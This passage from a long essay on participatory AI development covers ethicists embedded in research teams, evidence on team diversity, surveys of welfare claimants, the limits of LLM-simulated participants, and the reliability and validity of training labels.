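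Abramoff and Char ask what to do with physicians when an autonomous system gives patients better outcomes. The argument from automation bias assumes that the doctor's judgment is sometimes better than the system's. Salloch and Eriksen cite a 2019 review of 82 studies in which models that read medical images performed about as well as professionals, and models have improved a great deal since. As they improve further, doctors who overrule them will be wrong more often. Patients would still know things about themselves that the records leave out, and someone would still have to decide what the system should aim for, long before doctors use it with patients.

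### From the bedside to the laboratory

Pacia, Ravitsky and colleagues (2024), in *Early AI Lifecycle Co-Reasoning*, one of the 17 commentaries, move co-reasoning to the start of the AI lifecycle. It takes place within a research team that combines several disciplines, including ethics, instead of between a doctor and a patient. Stevens, Pacia and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of Research at the Intersection of Functional Genomics and Artificial Intelligence*, describe co-reasoning in such a team as each person openly taking part in shared decisions, over enough time for scientists and ethicists to build trust in each other.

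Their example is Cell Maps for AI, a project in a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) data-building programme. The project produces data on genes and proteins and combines them into maps of how human cells are organised. Developers can use the maps to build models whose workings are easier to follow, for instance from a mutation to a cell's response to a drug.

Before measuring anything, the team had to choose its cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories can keep growing long after a donor gave the original sample. Three considerations pulled in different directions:

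- *Consent*. Many older lines have vague consent documents or none. The main US rules on research with human subjects do not currently require consent for samples without names attached, but AI is making it easier to identify people from their genes.
- *Diversity*. Most widely available lines come from people of European descent, so models trained on them may work less well for others.
- *Reliability*. Scientists prefer lines that are easy to work with and that many others have studied, because earlier results allow comparison.

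An invented choice among three lines shows how these considerations conflict.

| Line | Consent | Donor's ancestry | Earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No record | European | Decades of results |
| B | Clear and documented | European | A moderate amount |
| C | Clear and documented | A group that research has neglected | Very little |

A biologist might begin by favouring A and an ethicist by favouring C. Exchanging reasons can show them that the choice depends on the map's purpose, which restating their preferences could not. The biologist can explain that errors in a map of C would be hard to detect without earlier results, and the ethicist can ask what the map is for. Stevens and colleagues doubt that diversity matters as much in basic research on how proteins interact as in research on differences between populations. If the map only has to show basic interactions, the case for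 C weakens and B may satisfy everyone. If developers will use it to predict how patients respond to drugs, leaving C out becomes much harder to defend.

This is integration in O'Neill's sense, because the purpose of the map helps to determine what diversity requires. Consent can be interpreted in a similar way. Where nobody can ask the donor, Stevens and colleagues encourage scientists to talk to descendants, patient groups or other relevant communities. But elsewhere they tell researchers to consider the variables by "weighing them against one another", which Salloch and Eriksen reject. Pacia and colleagues quote Salloch and Eriksen as recommending a "meaningful process of interrogating", but the published abstract has "integrating". In practice a team will probably need both integration and weighing. If A, B and C are the only lines available, reinterpretation can narrow the disagreement,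 but at some point the team must accept less of something it values.

### What the interviews found

The Hastings Center's *Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications of Functional Genomics Data Generation* reports what people connected with the Cell Maps project said about such decisions. Between June and November 2024, researchers interviewed 18 of them, including investigators and NIH participants, and estimate that this was about 85 per cent of the people they wanted to reach. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered choosing the problem, generating the data and evaluating it. Three researchers then sorted the transcripts by theme and met weekly to check that they were sorting consistently.

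Interviewees found some choices fairly easy, such as prioritizing transparency. Choosing a cell line was harder, and according to the study, discussion across disciplines supported that decision. With such high coverage, the findings probably give a fair picture of how this project's members saw their own work, but they are much weaker evidence that the discussion improved anything. The researchers did not compare the project with a team that chose its cell lines without an ethicist, or measure whether the resulting data or models were better. They leave the influence of this kind of teamwork on ethical deliberation to future research. Three of the study's seven authors had also written the commentary that recommends early co-reasoning, and another is the first author of the paper describing the project's data.

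### Whether early choices bind later ones

The case for reasoning early depends on the claim that early choices constrain later ones. This is plausible for cell lines. If a team measures only line A, no later modelling technique can recover what it would have learned from line C. The choice can also constrain other teams, because each new dataset on A gives other laboratories another reason to use it.

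In a broader test, Collins and colleagues combined 13 existing lifecycles for health-care AI into one with six steps: purpose, data, development, testing, application and wider effects. Monitoring, feedback, equity and the option of retiring the system apply throughout. At each step, a team asks which benefits and harms begin there. Collins and colleagues then traced three real cases back to their origins.

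The first example supports the claim. A commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care gave fewer resources to sick Black patients than to white patients who were no sicker. The harm began with data that reflected unequal care in the past. Collins and colleagues argue that correcting the results at the end could not fully remove the bias, but choosing data that better reflected illness could have addressed its cause.

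In the second case, researchers asked ChatGPT to improve the automatic alerts that doctors see in patient records, and it suggested "etanerfigut", a drug that doesn't exist. Collins and colleagues argue that both the benefit and the harm arise when the system is used. More data would not necessarily have helped, but a simple late safeguard, such as restricting the system to the names of real drugs, might have.

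The third case, the deterioration index, is mixed. Epic's financial incentives to hospitals complicated the index's purpose from the beginning, and the training data came from only three health systems. But a hospital could still have found the problem by testing the model locally, and many eventually stopped using it.

Collins and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their method, so the cases cannot show how often harm starts early. They do suggest a narrower claim, that early choices are hardest to change when they determine what information the data contain. The choice of labels is one example, as the pavement city discovered when it settled for complaints as labels. A poor threshold or a missing safeguard is much easier to fix later.

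### Ethicists on the team

In *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024) found that issues often arose across seven health projects that nobody could have foreseen during planning. To address this, they place an ethicist or social scientist in the development team from beginning to end.

McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, set out rules for this arrangement. The ethicist meets the developers regularly, not only when the developers notice a problem. One example is Jeantine Lunshof, who attends laboratory meetings at Harvard's Wyss Institute, helps to draft research protocols and co-writes papers. The team also agrees at the start who makes decisions and how to handle disagreements. McLennan and colleagues let the lead developer have the final say. They recognise that an ethicist may face people with far more power, and that a company may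 employ one mainly for appearances. By O'Neill's standard, an ethicist whom the lead developer can overrule without giving reasons is an adviser rather than a fellow worker.

Willem and colleagues give examples of what embedded researchers have contributed. In a project on brain implants, researchers observed how scientists dealt with patients and concluded that trials need exit plans, covering questions such as who maintains an implant after the trial ends. Another team built a program to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals. They decided it should consider a patient's quality of life after treatment as well as life expectancy, which changed the information the model used. In a third project, researchers tested models that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays and found that the gap in performance between men and women was wider among older patients, which left older women at a particular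 disadvantage.

These are stronger evidence than the Cell Maps interviews, because some of them identify a specific change or a fault the team could act on. But Willem and colleagues are describing their own projects, and nobody knows what the teams would have done without them. The ethicists on 4D PICTURE, a cancer-care project, warn in *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* that an ethicist so close to daily research may neglect more fundamental questions, such as the growing influence of large technology companies on health care.

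Collins and colleagues' process is cheaper than embedding an ethicist, since any team can go through its questions without hiring anyone, but an embedded ethicist can notice a problem that nobody has listed. The two would combine easily, with the ethicist using the lifecycle to decide what to raise and when. Collins and colleagues have not yet evaluated their process in practice, and they say it cannot settle how accurate a system must be for its benefits to outweigh its risks.

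### Consultation, ethics review and voting

The example of the three invented cell lines also shows how co-reasoning differs from consultation, a more familiar procedure. The project leader might email the biologist and the ethicist, receive one recommendation for A and one for C, and choose A. Neither adviser would have learned the other's reasons, and the leader would not have to reply to either of them.

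An ethics committee would instead ask whether the project may go ahead. It could approve A, because US rules do not currently require consent for samples without names. It might also see the project too late. McLennan and colleagues observe that committees often assess medical AI when it reaches clinical trials, after developers have finished much of the work. A committee's advantage is that it is independent of the team and can refuse permission, which an embedded ethicist usually cannot do.

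A vote would produce a decision even if the team never agreed. With two biologists and one ethicist, A might win by two to one without anyone asking what the map was for. Co-reasoning could raise that question and change people's minds, but it has no set point at which it ends. A team that still disagrees after hearing all the reasons needs another rule, such as a vote or a leader's decision. It can at least record the reasons on each side, so that a later team knows what it gave up by choosing as it did.

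### When no affected person is in the room

Co-reasoning among a project's own staff is not participation by Mushkani's definition, because nobody outside the team has any influence. It also falls short of the theory it comes from, since Salloch and Eriksen hold that there is "no way of identifying the relevant constraints" without listening to patients. When Pacia and colleagues moved co-reasoning from the bedside to the research team, they kept the exchange of reasons, but patients were no longer automatically included.

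Part of the loss is knowledge. Experts who share an assumption will not ask each other to defend it. In the cell-line example, the biologist and the ethicist might both assume that the danger in using A is that someone could identify the donor. The donor's family might object more to a company profiting from the cells, which anonymity would not prevent. The family also has a standing that the experts lack. An ethicist can argue that the team should respect the donor's wishes, but cannot give permission on the donor's behalf.

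Experts can try to imagine the views of people who are not taking part. In *Machine learning for precision medicine*, den Braven, Nichol and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 developers of health-care AI, who worked in five groups of four. Each group planned a research project on diabetes and then designed a tool for a health system. Social and ethical issues made up less than 10 per cent of the ideas they wrote down. When the groups repeated the second task while imagining that they were also patients of that health system, the share rose to almost 30 per cent.

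The first result is discouraging for teams that rely on discussion among developers alone. The second is promising but harder to interpret, because the imagined-patient task always came last and repeated a task the groups had just finished, so they may have had fewer technical points left to make. The tools were hypothetical, and the study did not test whether anyone would build a better one. Developers who imagine being patients also keep a developer's knowledge, income and confidence with doctors.

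The alternative is to invite the people themselves, as Mushkani and colleagues propose for every phase of their lifecycle. In one project that Willem and colleagues describe, nurses and robotics engineers built a Lego model of a care robot together and argued about the values it should express. Nursing students in the same project had already suggested uses that the engineers hadn't thought of.

Community members can be invited into a project after the decisions that matter most for a model's labels have been made. *Oesophageal cancer multi-disciplinary tool* describes a British cancer tool whose developers brought patient representatives into a group of 17 with programmers, computer scientists and clinicians. Their interviews and workshops began in March 2023. One of the tool's tasks was to predict which treatment a hospital team would choose, which it learned from the records of patients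 treated between 2009 and November 2022. The patient representatives could have argued for predicting something else, such as which treatment patients were later glad to have had, but they had no part in the treatment decisions that the model learned to treat as correct.

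## Who can speak for the people affected

The British cancer tool at least had patient representatives. Many projects have none, because affected people can be hard to find, expensive to pay properly or too ill to attend. The team may instead rely on the mix of people it employs, ask professionals who serve the affected group, poll the wider public, or ask a language model to answer as an affected person would.

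### Why a mixed team might make fewer mistakes

The argument for a diverse development team is that people with different backgrounds make different mistakes, so a mixed group catches more of them. Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose three engineers each estimate what percentage of Riverside's pavement is dangerous, and the team uses the average. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, sets out the relevant formula, which the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page use to explain the value of diversity:

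(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

Here θ is the true percentage, each sᵢ is one engineer's estimate, and c is the team's average. The team's error equals the average member's error minus the team's diversity, all measured as squared distances. Three hypothetical teams illustrate this for Riverside, where the true figure is 20 per cent.

| Team's estimates | Team's average | Average member's error | Diversity | Group's error |
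|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 8, 10, 30 | 16 | 114.7 | 98.7 | 16 |
| 8, 10, 0 | 6 | 214.7 | 18.7 | 196 |

In the second team, someone who says 30 replaces the engineer who said 12. The newcomer is slightly less accurate but errs in the opposite direction, so the group's error falls from 100 to 16. The third team is also more diverse than the first, but its error is nearly twice as large because its newcomer errs further in the same direction as everyone else. Page blamed the madness of crowds on like-minded people in a lecture, and Romaniega objects that a diverse crowd can also be badly wrong.

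So the newcomer's errors have to run in a different direction from the team's without being much larger. The team also has to use the newcomer's estimate, which it won't if the lead engineer just picks a number. And the question has to have a right answer. There is a correct figure for the share of dangerous pavement once somebody has defined "dangerous", but there may be no correct definition.

Hong and Page also proved a bolder theorem, known as "diversity trumps ability", about groups whose members take turns improving a solution. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that members of a diverse group search in more directions and are less likely to get stuck in the same place, while the best individual performers often search in similar ways. Romaniega shows that the theorem assumes everyone judges solutions by the same standard, nobody ever makes a solution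 worse, and someone can always improve on an answer that falls short of the best, which together make it hard for the group to fail.

*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research showing that diversity matters more than individual ability when a group estimates a quantity, but that ability tends to matter more when the problem is technical and difficult. A diverse team might therefore help a city estimate how many streets its complaint line misses, but do little to fix a bug in the code.

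"Diversity" also has several meanings. A team's members may differ in gender, ethnicity or age, or in discipline, as when an ethicist joins a group of biologists. Neither kind of diversity guarantees direct experience of the system. A team of men and women from five countries and four professions may include nobody who has used a wheelchair on a Riverside street. According to *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, different concepts of diversity are often supported by different reasons, and ignoring this can lead to unjustified inferences. For example, evidence that an ethicist improved a project does not show that hiring more women would.

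### The experiment with 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, ran an experiment that is old by the standards of AI but unusually direct. About 400 machine-learning engineers, mostly from a university bootcamp and otherwise freelancers, each built a model to predict people's maths performance from the biographical details on a job application. The models made 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 people whose test results the researchers already had. The researchers assigned each engineer at random to one of four conditions:

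- biased training data
- representative training data
- the biased data, with a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the biased data, with the reminder and a short guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples

An abstract of *Biased Programmers?* calls the biased data a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. The researchers also tested the models for discrimination by having them score candidates who were identical except for gender.

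Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. Unexpectedly, a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance rather than their bias. The guide reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. But they did find that engineers from the same demographic group, particularly of the same gender, tended to make similar errors. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's was therefore more accurate than averaging two men's, because the woman's predictions were equally good but had different mistakes, as in the second row of the table above. The two findings are easy to confuse, and VentureBeat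 had to correct both its headline and its article after misinterpreting them.

The result about data is the strongest, because the researchers assigned the data at random. They could not assign gender or ethnicity, so the demographic results compare people who may also differ in training or experience. Only about 5 per cent of the engineers, perhaps 20 people, were Black or Latino, too few to say much about them. The short paper also gives no effect sizes, so the benefit of averaging could be large or slight.

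The engineers also did not work in teams. The researchers combined their predictions afterwards, which tests whether errors cancel out but not whether colleagues listen to each other. Every engineer received the same target, a maths score, so none of them could object that it was the wrong thing to predict about a job applicant. A person with a different background might be most useful for catching that kind of mistake.

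### What practitioners say

Interviews cover some of what the experiment left out. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, spoke to 25 people on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. One project was a sign language translation system. A team member said having a deaf colleague "completely changed the way we worked", and another recalled it made the team reconsider how people would interact with the system. A third participant described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo and other visible skin conditions.

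In the doctoral thesis *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) reports that practitioners named early attention to ethics and team diversity as "one of the most effective strategies" against bias. The thesis lists nine interviewees in its abstract but eleven in its findings chapter. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), another case study, treats a team of similar people as a warning sign of bias, based on practitioners' accounts.

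These interviews can show how a colleague changed a project, but they are weak evidence that diverse teams build fairer systems. De Souza Santos and colleagues did not compare the teams with less diverse ones or measure bias in what the teams built, and they chose projects partly by who was available. Participants knew the topic and were not anonymous to the researchers, who acknowledge that people may have given answers that sounded good. No participant described conflict or any other drawback of diversity, although earlier research on software teams has found both.

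The experiment deserves more weight on whether an engineer's demographic group predicts less biased code. It has little bearing on the deaf colleague, who drew on direct experience and affected the design long before there were any predictions to average. Researchers could add such a colleague to some teams and measure what they build, but no one seems to have done this. De Souza Santos and colleagues say that little empirical work has examined how team diversity affects fairness in AI development.

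Membership of a group may matter more for recognising harm than for writing code. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a paper on red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour), cites research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. A company that relies on its own staff to notice such harm gives them an extra job. *Organization Matters* (2025) notes that work on responsible AI often falls to marginalised employees, who do it voluntarily and rarely advance their careers by it. One of Malone-Gawu's interviewees described becoming "the conscience in the room".

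### Asking the wider public

Governments use AI to speed up decisions about welfare benefits and sometimes, as in an Amsterdam pilot, to select applications for fraud checks. They can easily poll the public about these systems, but most people do not claim benefits. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested how well non-claimants can answer on claimants' behalf, using three studies with a total of 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain.

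The first study included 987 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth were claimants. Participants compared a public servant with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more applications. They rated their preference for each of 36 combinations of speed and error, from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest answered as they thought the other group (claimants or non-claimants) would.

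Claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. Non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points, so they would have done about as well by giving their own opinions. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points, but only 95 claimants made those guesses, and the underestimate could plausibly be anywhere from half a point to nine points.

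In the second study, 1,462 people in Britain answered questions about Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Just under half were receiving it. This time participants earned 3p for each guess within five points of the other group's average, and could add up to 60p to their £1.60 fee. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points; the real gap between the groups was 5.7 points. Claimants' guesses were off by 0.9 points, which could have been due to chance. Dong and colleagues found no good evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits, knew claimants or expected to claim soon.

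The third study complicates this pattern. When 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Non-claimants misjudged how much both speed and accuracy mattered to claimants, but claimants were about as wrong about how much accuracy mattered to non-claimants.

The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) presents the finding as an overestimate of claimants' trust in AI. But participants said who should handle an application, and a claimant might trust the program's accuracy but still want a person to talk to. The errors are also small on a 100-point scale, though they matter because they all push policy in the same direction. If claimants made up a fifth of a national poll, a gap of 5.9 points between them and non-claimants would put the poll's average 1.2 points from the view of non-claimants and 4.7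 points from the view of claimants, whose benefits are at stake. Asking non-claimants to consider claimants' interests would do little to correct this imbalance.

### Professionals who serve them

Caseworkers are well placed to say what commonly goes wrong, because they have seen hundreds of applications while most claimants know only their own. Dong and colleagues accept that seeing many cases teaches caseworkers and developers about people's needs, but warn that a technical outlook may lead them to overvalue some measures of performance. The studies did not test caseworkers separately. Knowing a claimant did not seem to help members of the public, but caseworkers may learn more from processing claims.

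Professionals also see a selected group. A physiotherapist in Riverside meets people who fell on a broken slab, but not those who stopped going out because they were afraid of falling. Professionals have their own interests too. For example, a system that makes claimants wait on the phone may save caseworkers an hour a day. It seems sensible to rely on professionals for what they have observed and to be more careful when they say what people want. Salloch and Eriksen's clinician, who doubted that patients could understand uncertainty, was speaking for patients without having checked.

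Small children and people with advanced dementia cannot attend a workshop, so someone has to speak for them. The project should record who did, so that nobody later mistakes a teacher's opinion for a child's.

### Simulated participants

A researcher can simulate a participant by giving a language model a description, such as a person's age, country and values, and asking it to answer as that person. This takes minutes and costs very little. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) simulated 14,000 respondents, each from the details of one real participant in a 28-country European survey, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 questions about attitudes.

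The simulated answers had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with those of the matched person, where 1 would be a perfect match. They were much closer to the average answer of people with the same profile, at 0.55 to 0.59. Real people's answers had a correlation of just 0.44 with that average, so the models' answers were more typical of the profile than those of the people they imitated. The profile determined the simulated answers 2.4 to 3.2 times as strongly as the real ones, and running the model again restored little of the missing variety.

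Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models' simulations of people's answers with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On American attitudes, the best model only tied with the table. On values across 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The models also exaggerated differences between groups. Political leaning explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' actual confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the simulated answers.

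This loss of variety is a serious fault in a substitute for a community. If the city in the pavement example simulated 50 wheelchair users, it might get 50 requests for ramps and miss the person who mainly wants somewhere to rest. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, found a similar loss in earlier models, in studies with 3,200 participants across 16 identities. The problem may be worse where models have less training data. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports that evaluators in Bangladesh rated human answers above simulated ones for every type of persona.

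Simulation does better at predicting groups. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) tested 382 cases in which a group's answers differed from the national result. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which are stronger than the models in the other studies, predicted the direction of the difference correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Imam's own specialised model was right 84 per cent of the time, and a conventional statistical model 77 per cent. Imam's company sells a simulation product, but even these figures show only a modest gain over ordinary statistics.

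The most favourable case for simulation is a "digital twin", which imitates one person using a long record of that person's answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins, built from interviews and surveys, that reproduced people's other answers 86 per cent as consistently as those people did when asked again. But someone first has to find and interview each person, which is the work that simulation was supposed to save. Suchecki and Florès also cite 19 studies in which the correlation between twins and the people they imitated averaged only about 0.2.

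Better models may close some of these gaps. But even if a model predicted perfectly what every Riverside resident would say about the pavement system, the residents would not have agreed to anything. They could not hear the engineer's reasons and change their minds, or hold the city to a promise. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that people have political standing as well as opinions, so they must be able to correct a model's account of them and contest how much it counts.

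The dispute has already reached British health research. Panelyze, a system based on the chatbot Claude, simulates panels of patients. Its developers built it because patient panels draw too heavily on majority groups, and they present the simulation as a first step before human involvement. *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* (Lammons, Wallis and colleagues, 2026), an opinion piece by three organisers of patient involvement and a member of the public, replies that marginalised people are not "merely data gaps to be simulated". It argues that researchers who consult software never learn how to reach the people they are missing. The piece does not test Panelyze, but its objection holds even if the system predicts patients' answers well. A simulation could still help a team find confusing questions before taking up real patients' time, one of the uses Suchecki and Florès support.

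### Choosing among the people affected

Efforts to recruit a mixed group of affected people often fall short. *STAR* (2024) notes that in earlier red-teaming studies most participants were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, even where organisers had tried to recruit more widely. The claimant study has a similar limit. Dong and colleagues recruited all their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, so claimants without internet access could not take part.

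Unequal recruitment and unequal attendance compound each other. Suppose Riverside has 1,000 tenants and 1,000 homeowners, and the city's mailing list reaches half of the tenants and 90 per cent of the owners. The meeting is unpaid and held on a weekday evening, so only 2 per cent of the tenants who hear about it can come, compared with 10 per cent of the owners. That means 10 tenants and 90 owners attend. If payment and childcare triple the tenants' rate, 30 will come. If the city also fixes its mailing list to reach 90 per cent of tenants, 54 will. Tenants are far outnumbered with either measure alone and are still a minority with both.

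A panel can represent a community by resembling it or by having its authority to speak for it. A random draw with quotas can produce a panel that closely resembles the community, but nobody in the community chose the members, and they answer to no one. A tenants' association can send a delegate who has to report back and whom it can replace, as the Norwegian metalworkers' union could, though the people who run associations may be unlike most tenants. Resemblance matters more for finding out how common a problem is, but a panel that accepts a compromise on other people's behalf needs their authority more than it needs to resemble them.

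Giving one claimant a seat on a committee is a poor way to make it reflect claimants' views. In the British part of the claimant study, when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, participants' answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, about five times the average gap between claimants and non-claimants. A single claimant could therefore easily be further from the typical claimant's view than the average non-claimant is.

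The definition of the group can also exclude the people with the most at stake. Dong and colleagues counted people in Britain as claimants if they were receiving Universal Credit. Someone whom a fast but inaccurate system had wrongly refused would therefore have counted as a non-claimant. To find such people, an organiser has to start from the list of everyone who applied.

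## Ground truth as a measurement

Even after a city finds the right people to ask, it still has to decide how far to trust their answers. A resident's complaint and an inspector's grade are both proxies for danger, and social scientists judge such measurements by their reliability and validity. *Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different annotators, agree. *Validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure.

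Jacobs and Wallach illustrate poor reliability with Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model that rates teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so something was probably wrong with the measurement. Labelling projects usually check reliability by giving the same items to several annotators and counting how often they agree, and seldom by repeating the measurement a year later.

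### Two inspectors who agree

Suppose two inspectors grade the same 100 streets for the pavement city, without conferring.

| | Inspector B: dangerous | Inspector B: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector A: dangerous** | 14 | 3 |
| **Inspector A: sound** | 2 | 81 |

They agree on 95 streets. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because both call most streets sound. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement with what two people would reach by handing out the same numbers of each grade at random:

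κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Inspector A calls 17 streets dangerous and inspector B calls 16, so chance agreement is 0.17 × 0.16 + 0.83 × 0.84, or about 0.72. Kappa is then 0.82, which most teams would consider very good.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two automated annotators gave the same yes-or-no label to 97 per cent of the answers they checked, but kappa was only 0.60 because one of the labels rarely applied. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), which tested language models as annotators of Bengali social media posts, found that the models agreed most on common fallback labels, such as "No" for sarcasm, and that their agreement on rarer labels was close to chance.

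The two inspectors pass this stricter test, but they still grade the streets poorly. The city gave both a gauge and told them to fail any street with a crack or raised slab above a certain size. Of the 100 streets, 30 are dangerous. Both inspectors fail the 14 that have a fault the gauge detects. They pass the other 16, where the pavement is smooth but slopes steeply enough to tip a wheelchair. Their five disagreements are over borderline cracks that endanger nobody.

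The inspectors measure cracks very reliably, but they both miss the same 16 dangerous streets, more than half of all the dangerous ones. The usual way of checking labels would not help, because a third inspector sent to settle the disagreements would examine five harmless streets and none of the 16.

### Four kinds of validity

Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity, and four of them are especially useful for judging labels.

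*Content validity* concerns whether a measure covers everything relevant to the construct and nothing else. The crack rule fails because it omits slope. People may also disagree about what belongs in the construct, since "dangerous" means one thing to a jogger and another to someone who uses a wheelchair. Some traditions require everyone to agree on one meaning before measuring anything. Jacobs and Wallach think it more practical to require a team to state which meaning it has chosen, so the city would at least have to write down whose danger it was measuring.

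*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Suppose the city hires a van that scans pavements for cracks with a laser, and its results match the inspectors' grades on 96 streets. Neither the laser nor the grades account for slope, so their agreement wouldn't reveal that omission. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a measure with one that hasn't been properly validated can give "a false sense of security". COMPAS scores, for example, would probably correlate with those of any other tool that counts arrests as crimes.

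They also point out that, with this test, people tend to distrust a new measure that departs from the established one and to find a new measure that matches it unnecessary. This could easily happen to Riverside's residents. If they disagree with the inspectors, the city may decide that the residents are wrong, even though the comparison can't show which side made the mistake. If they agree, the city may decide that asking them was a waste of money.

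A measure has *predictive validity* if it predicts something that should be related to the construct but wasn't used to create the measure. The city could check whether streets with bad grades produce more hospital visits for falls. Testing on held-out streets can't replace this check, because the answers come from the same labels. The algorithm that gave too little extra care to sick Black patients failed this kind of check. It used past spending as a sign of medical need, and researchers found the fault by comparing its predictions with patients' actual health. Only 18 per cent of the patients it picked out were Black. The check worked because the health records came from outside the model. Hospital visits would be a weaker check for the city, because a wheelchair user who avoids a sloping street never falls there.

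*Consequential validity* concerns the effects of acting on the measurements, including effects on society. If crews go only where the grades are bad, they will grind down raised slabs and leave the slopes alone. Wheelchair users will avoid the sloped streets, so the hospital will record few accidents there, and the grades will seem right.

For Jacobs and Wallach, validity is a matter of degree, and people establish it by arguing from several kinds of evidence. A kappa of 0.82 is one fairly weak piece of evidence.

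### Separating the sources of error

Annotators usually disagree far more than the two inspectors do, and the pattern of their disagreement can be informative. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model that survey researchers have long used for errors in people's answers. If someone who watches three hours of television a day reports two hours in one interview and four in another, each answer is a true value plus an error:

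Yᵢₜ = μᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here i is the person, t is the occasion, μ is the true value and ε is the error. In labelling, the truth belongs to the item and not to the person who answers. The label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t is therefore

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

Chew and colleagues then divide the error into three parts, which gives

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

- μⱼ is the true label of the item, such as the real condition of a street.
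- βⱼ is the difficulty of the item, which affects everyone who labels it. A blurred photograph is hard for every inspector.
- ρᵢ is a lasting tendency of the annotator, such as leniency or lack of training, and it follows that person from item to item.
- σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise. An inspector who is tired or cold may grade a street differently the next morning.

Because most labels are categories, Chew and colleagues treat the sum as a hidden leaning towards the correct answer rather than as the label itself, and convert it into a probability with a standard S-shaped curve. Suppose the sum is 2.2 for an average inspector on an easy street, which corresponds to a 90 per cent chance of a correct grade. On a difficult street, where βⱼ is −2.2, the sum is zero and the chance is 50 per cent. An inspector whose tendency lowers the sum by 0.5 will be right 85 per cent of the time on the easy street,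 a drop of 5 percentage points, and 38 per cent of the time on the difficult one, a drop of 12.

All this assumes that each street has one true grade. For judgments such as whether a remark is offensive, Chew and colleagues let each annotator have a truth of their own:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The new term, δᵢⱼ, is the stable difference between annotator i's reading of item j and the shared one. It is easy to confuse with ρᵢ, the annotator's tendency to err. In this version of the model, an error is a label that the annotator would reject on reflection. Suppose the item is the remark "Whatever you say, boss". An annotator who believes that sarcasm is offensive but keeps failing to notice it has a tendency to err. An annotator who notices the sarcasm and sincerely considers it harmless has a different truth.

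### Testing the model on 500 items

Chew and colleagues test which version suits a task by comparing how much variation comes from the items with how much comes from the annotators. If there is one shared truth, most disagreement should be on difficult items, and who the annotators are should matter little. If annotators hold different truths, most of the variation should be between annotators, and some pairs should accept each other's reasoning more often than others.

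Chew and colleagues tried this on a published set of 500 language-inference items. Each item has two statements, and an annotator decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled the items and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written it. Chew and colleagues used these 7,710 judgments to estimate how much each source contributed to the chance that one person would accept another's answer.

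| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| The person judging | 1.16 | 49% |
| The item | 0.94 | 40% |
| The particular pair of labeller and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| The person who wrote the label | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single shared truth, but the variances suggest a mixture of the two.

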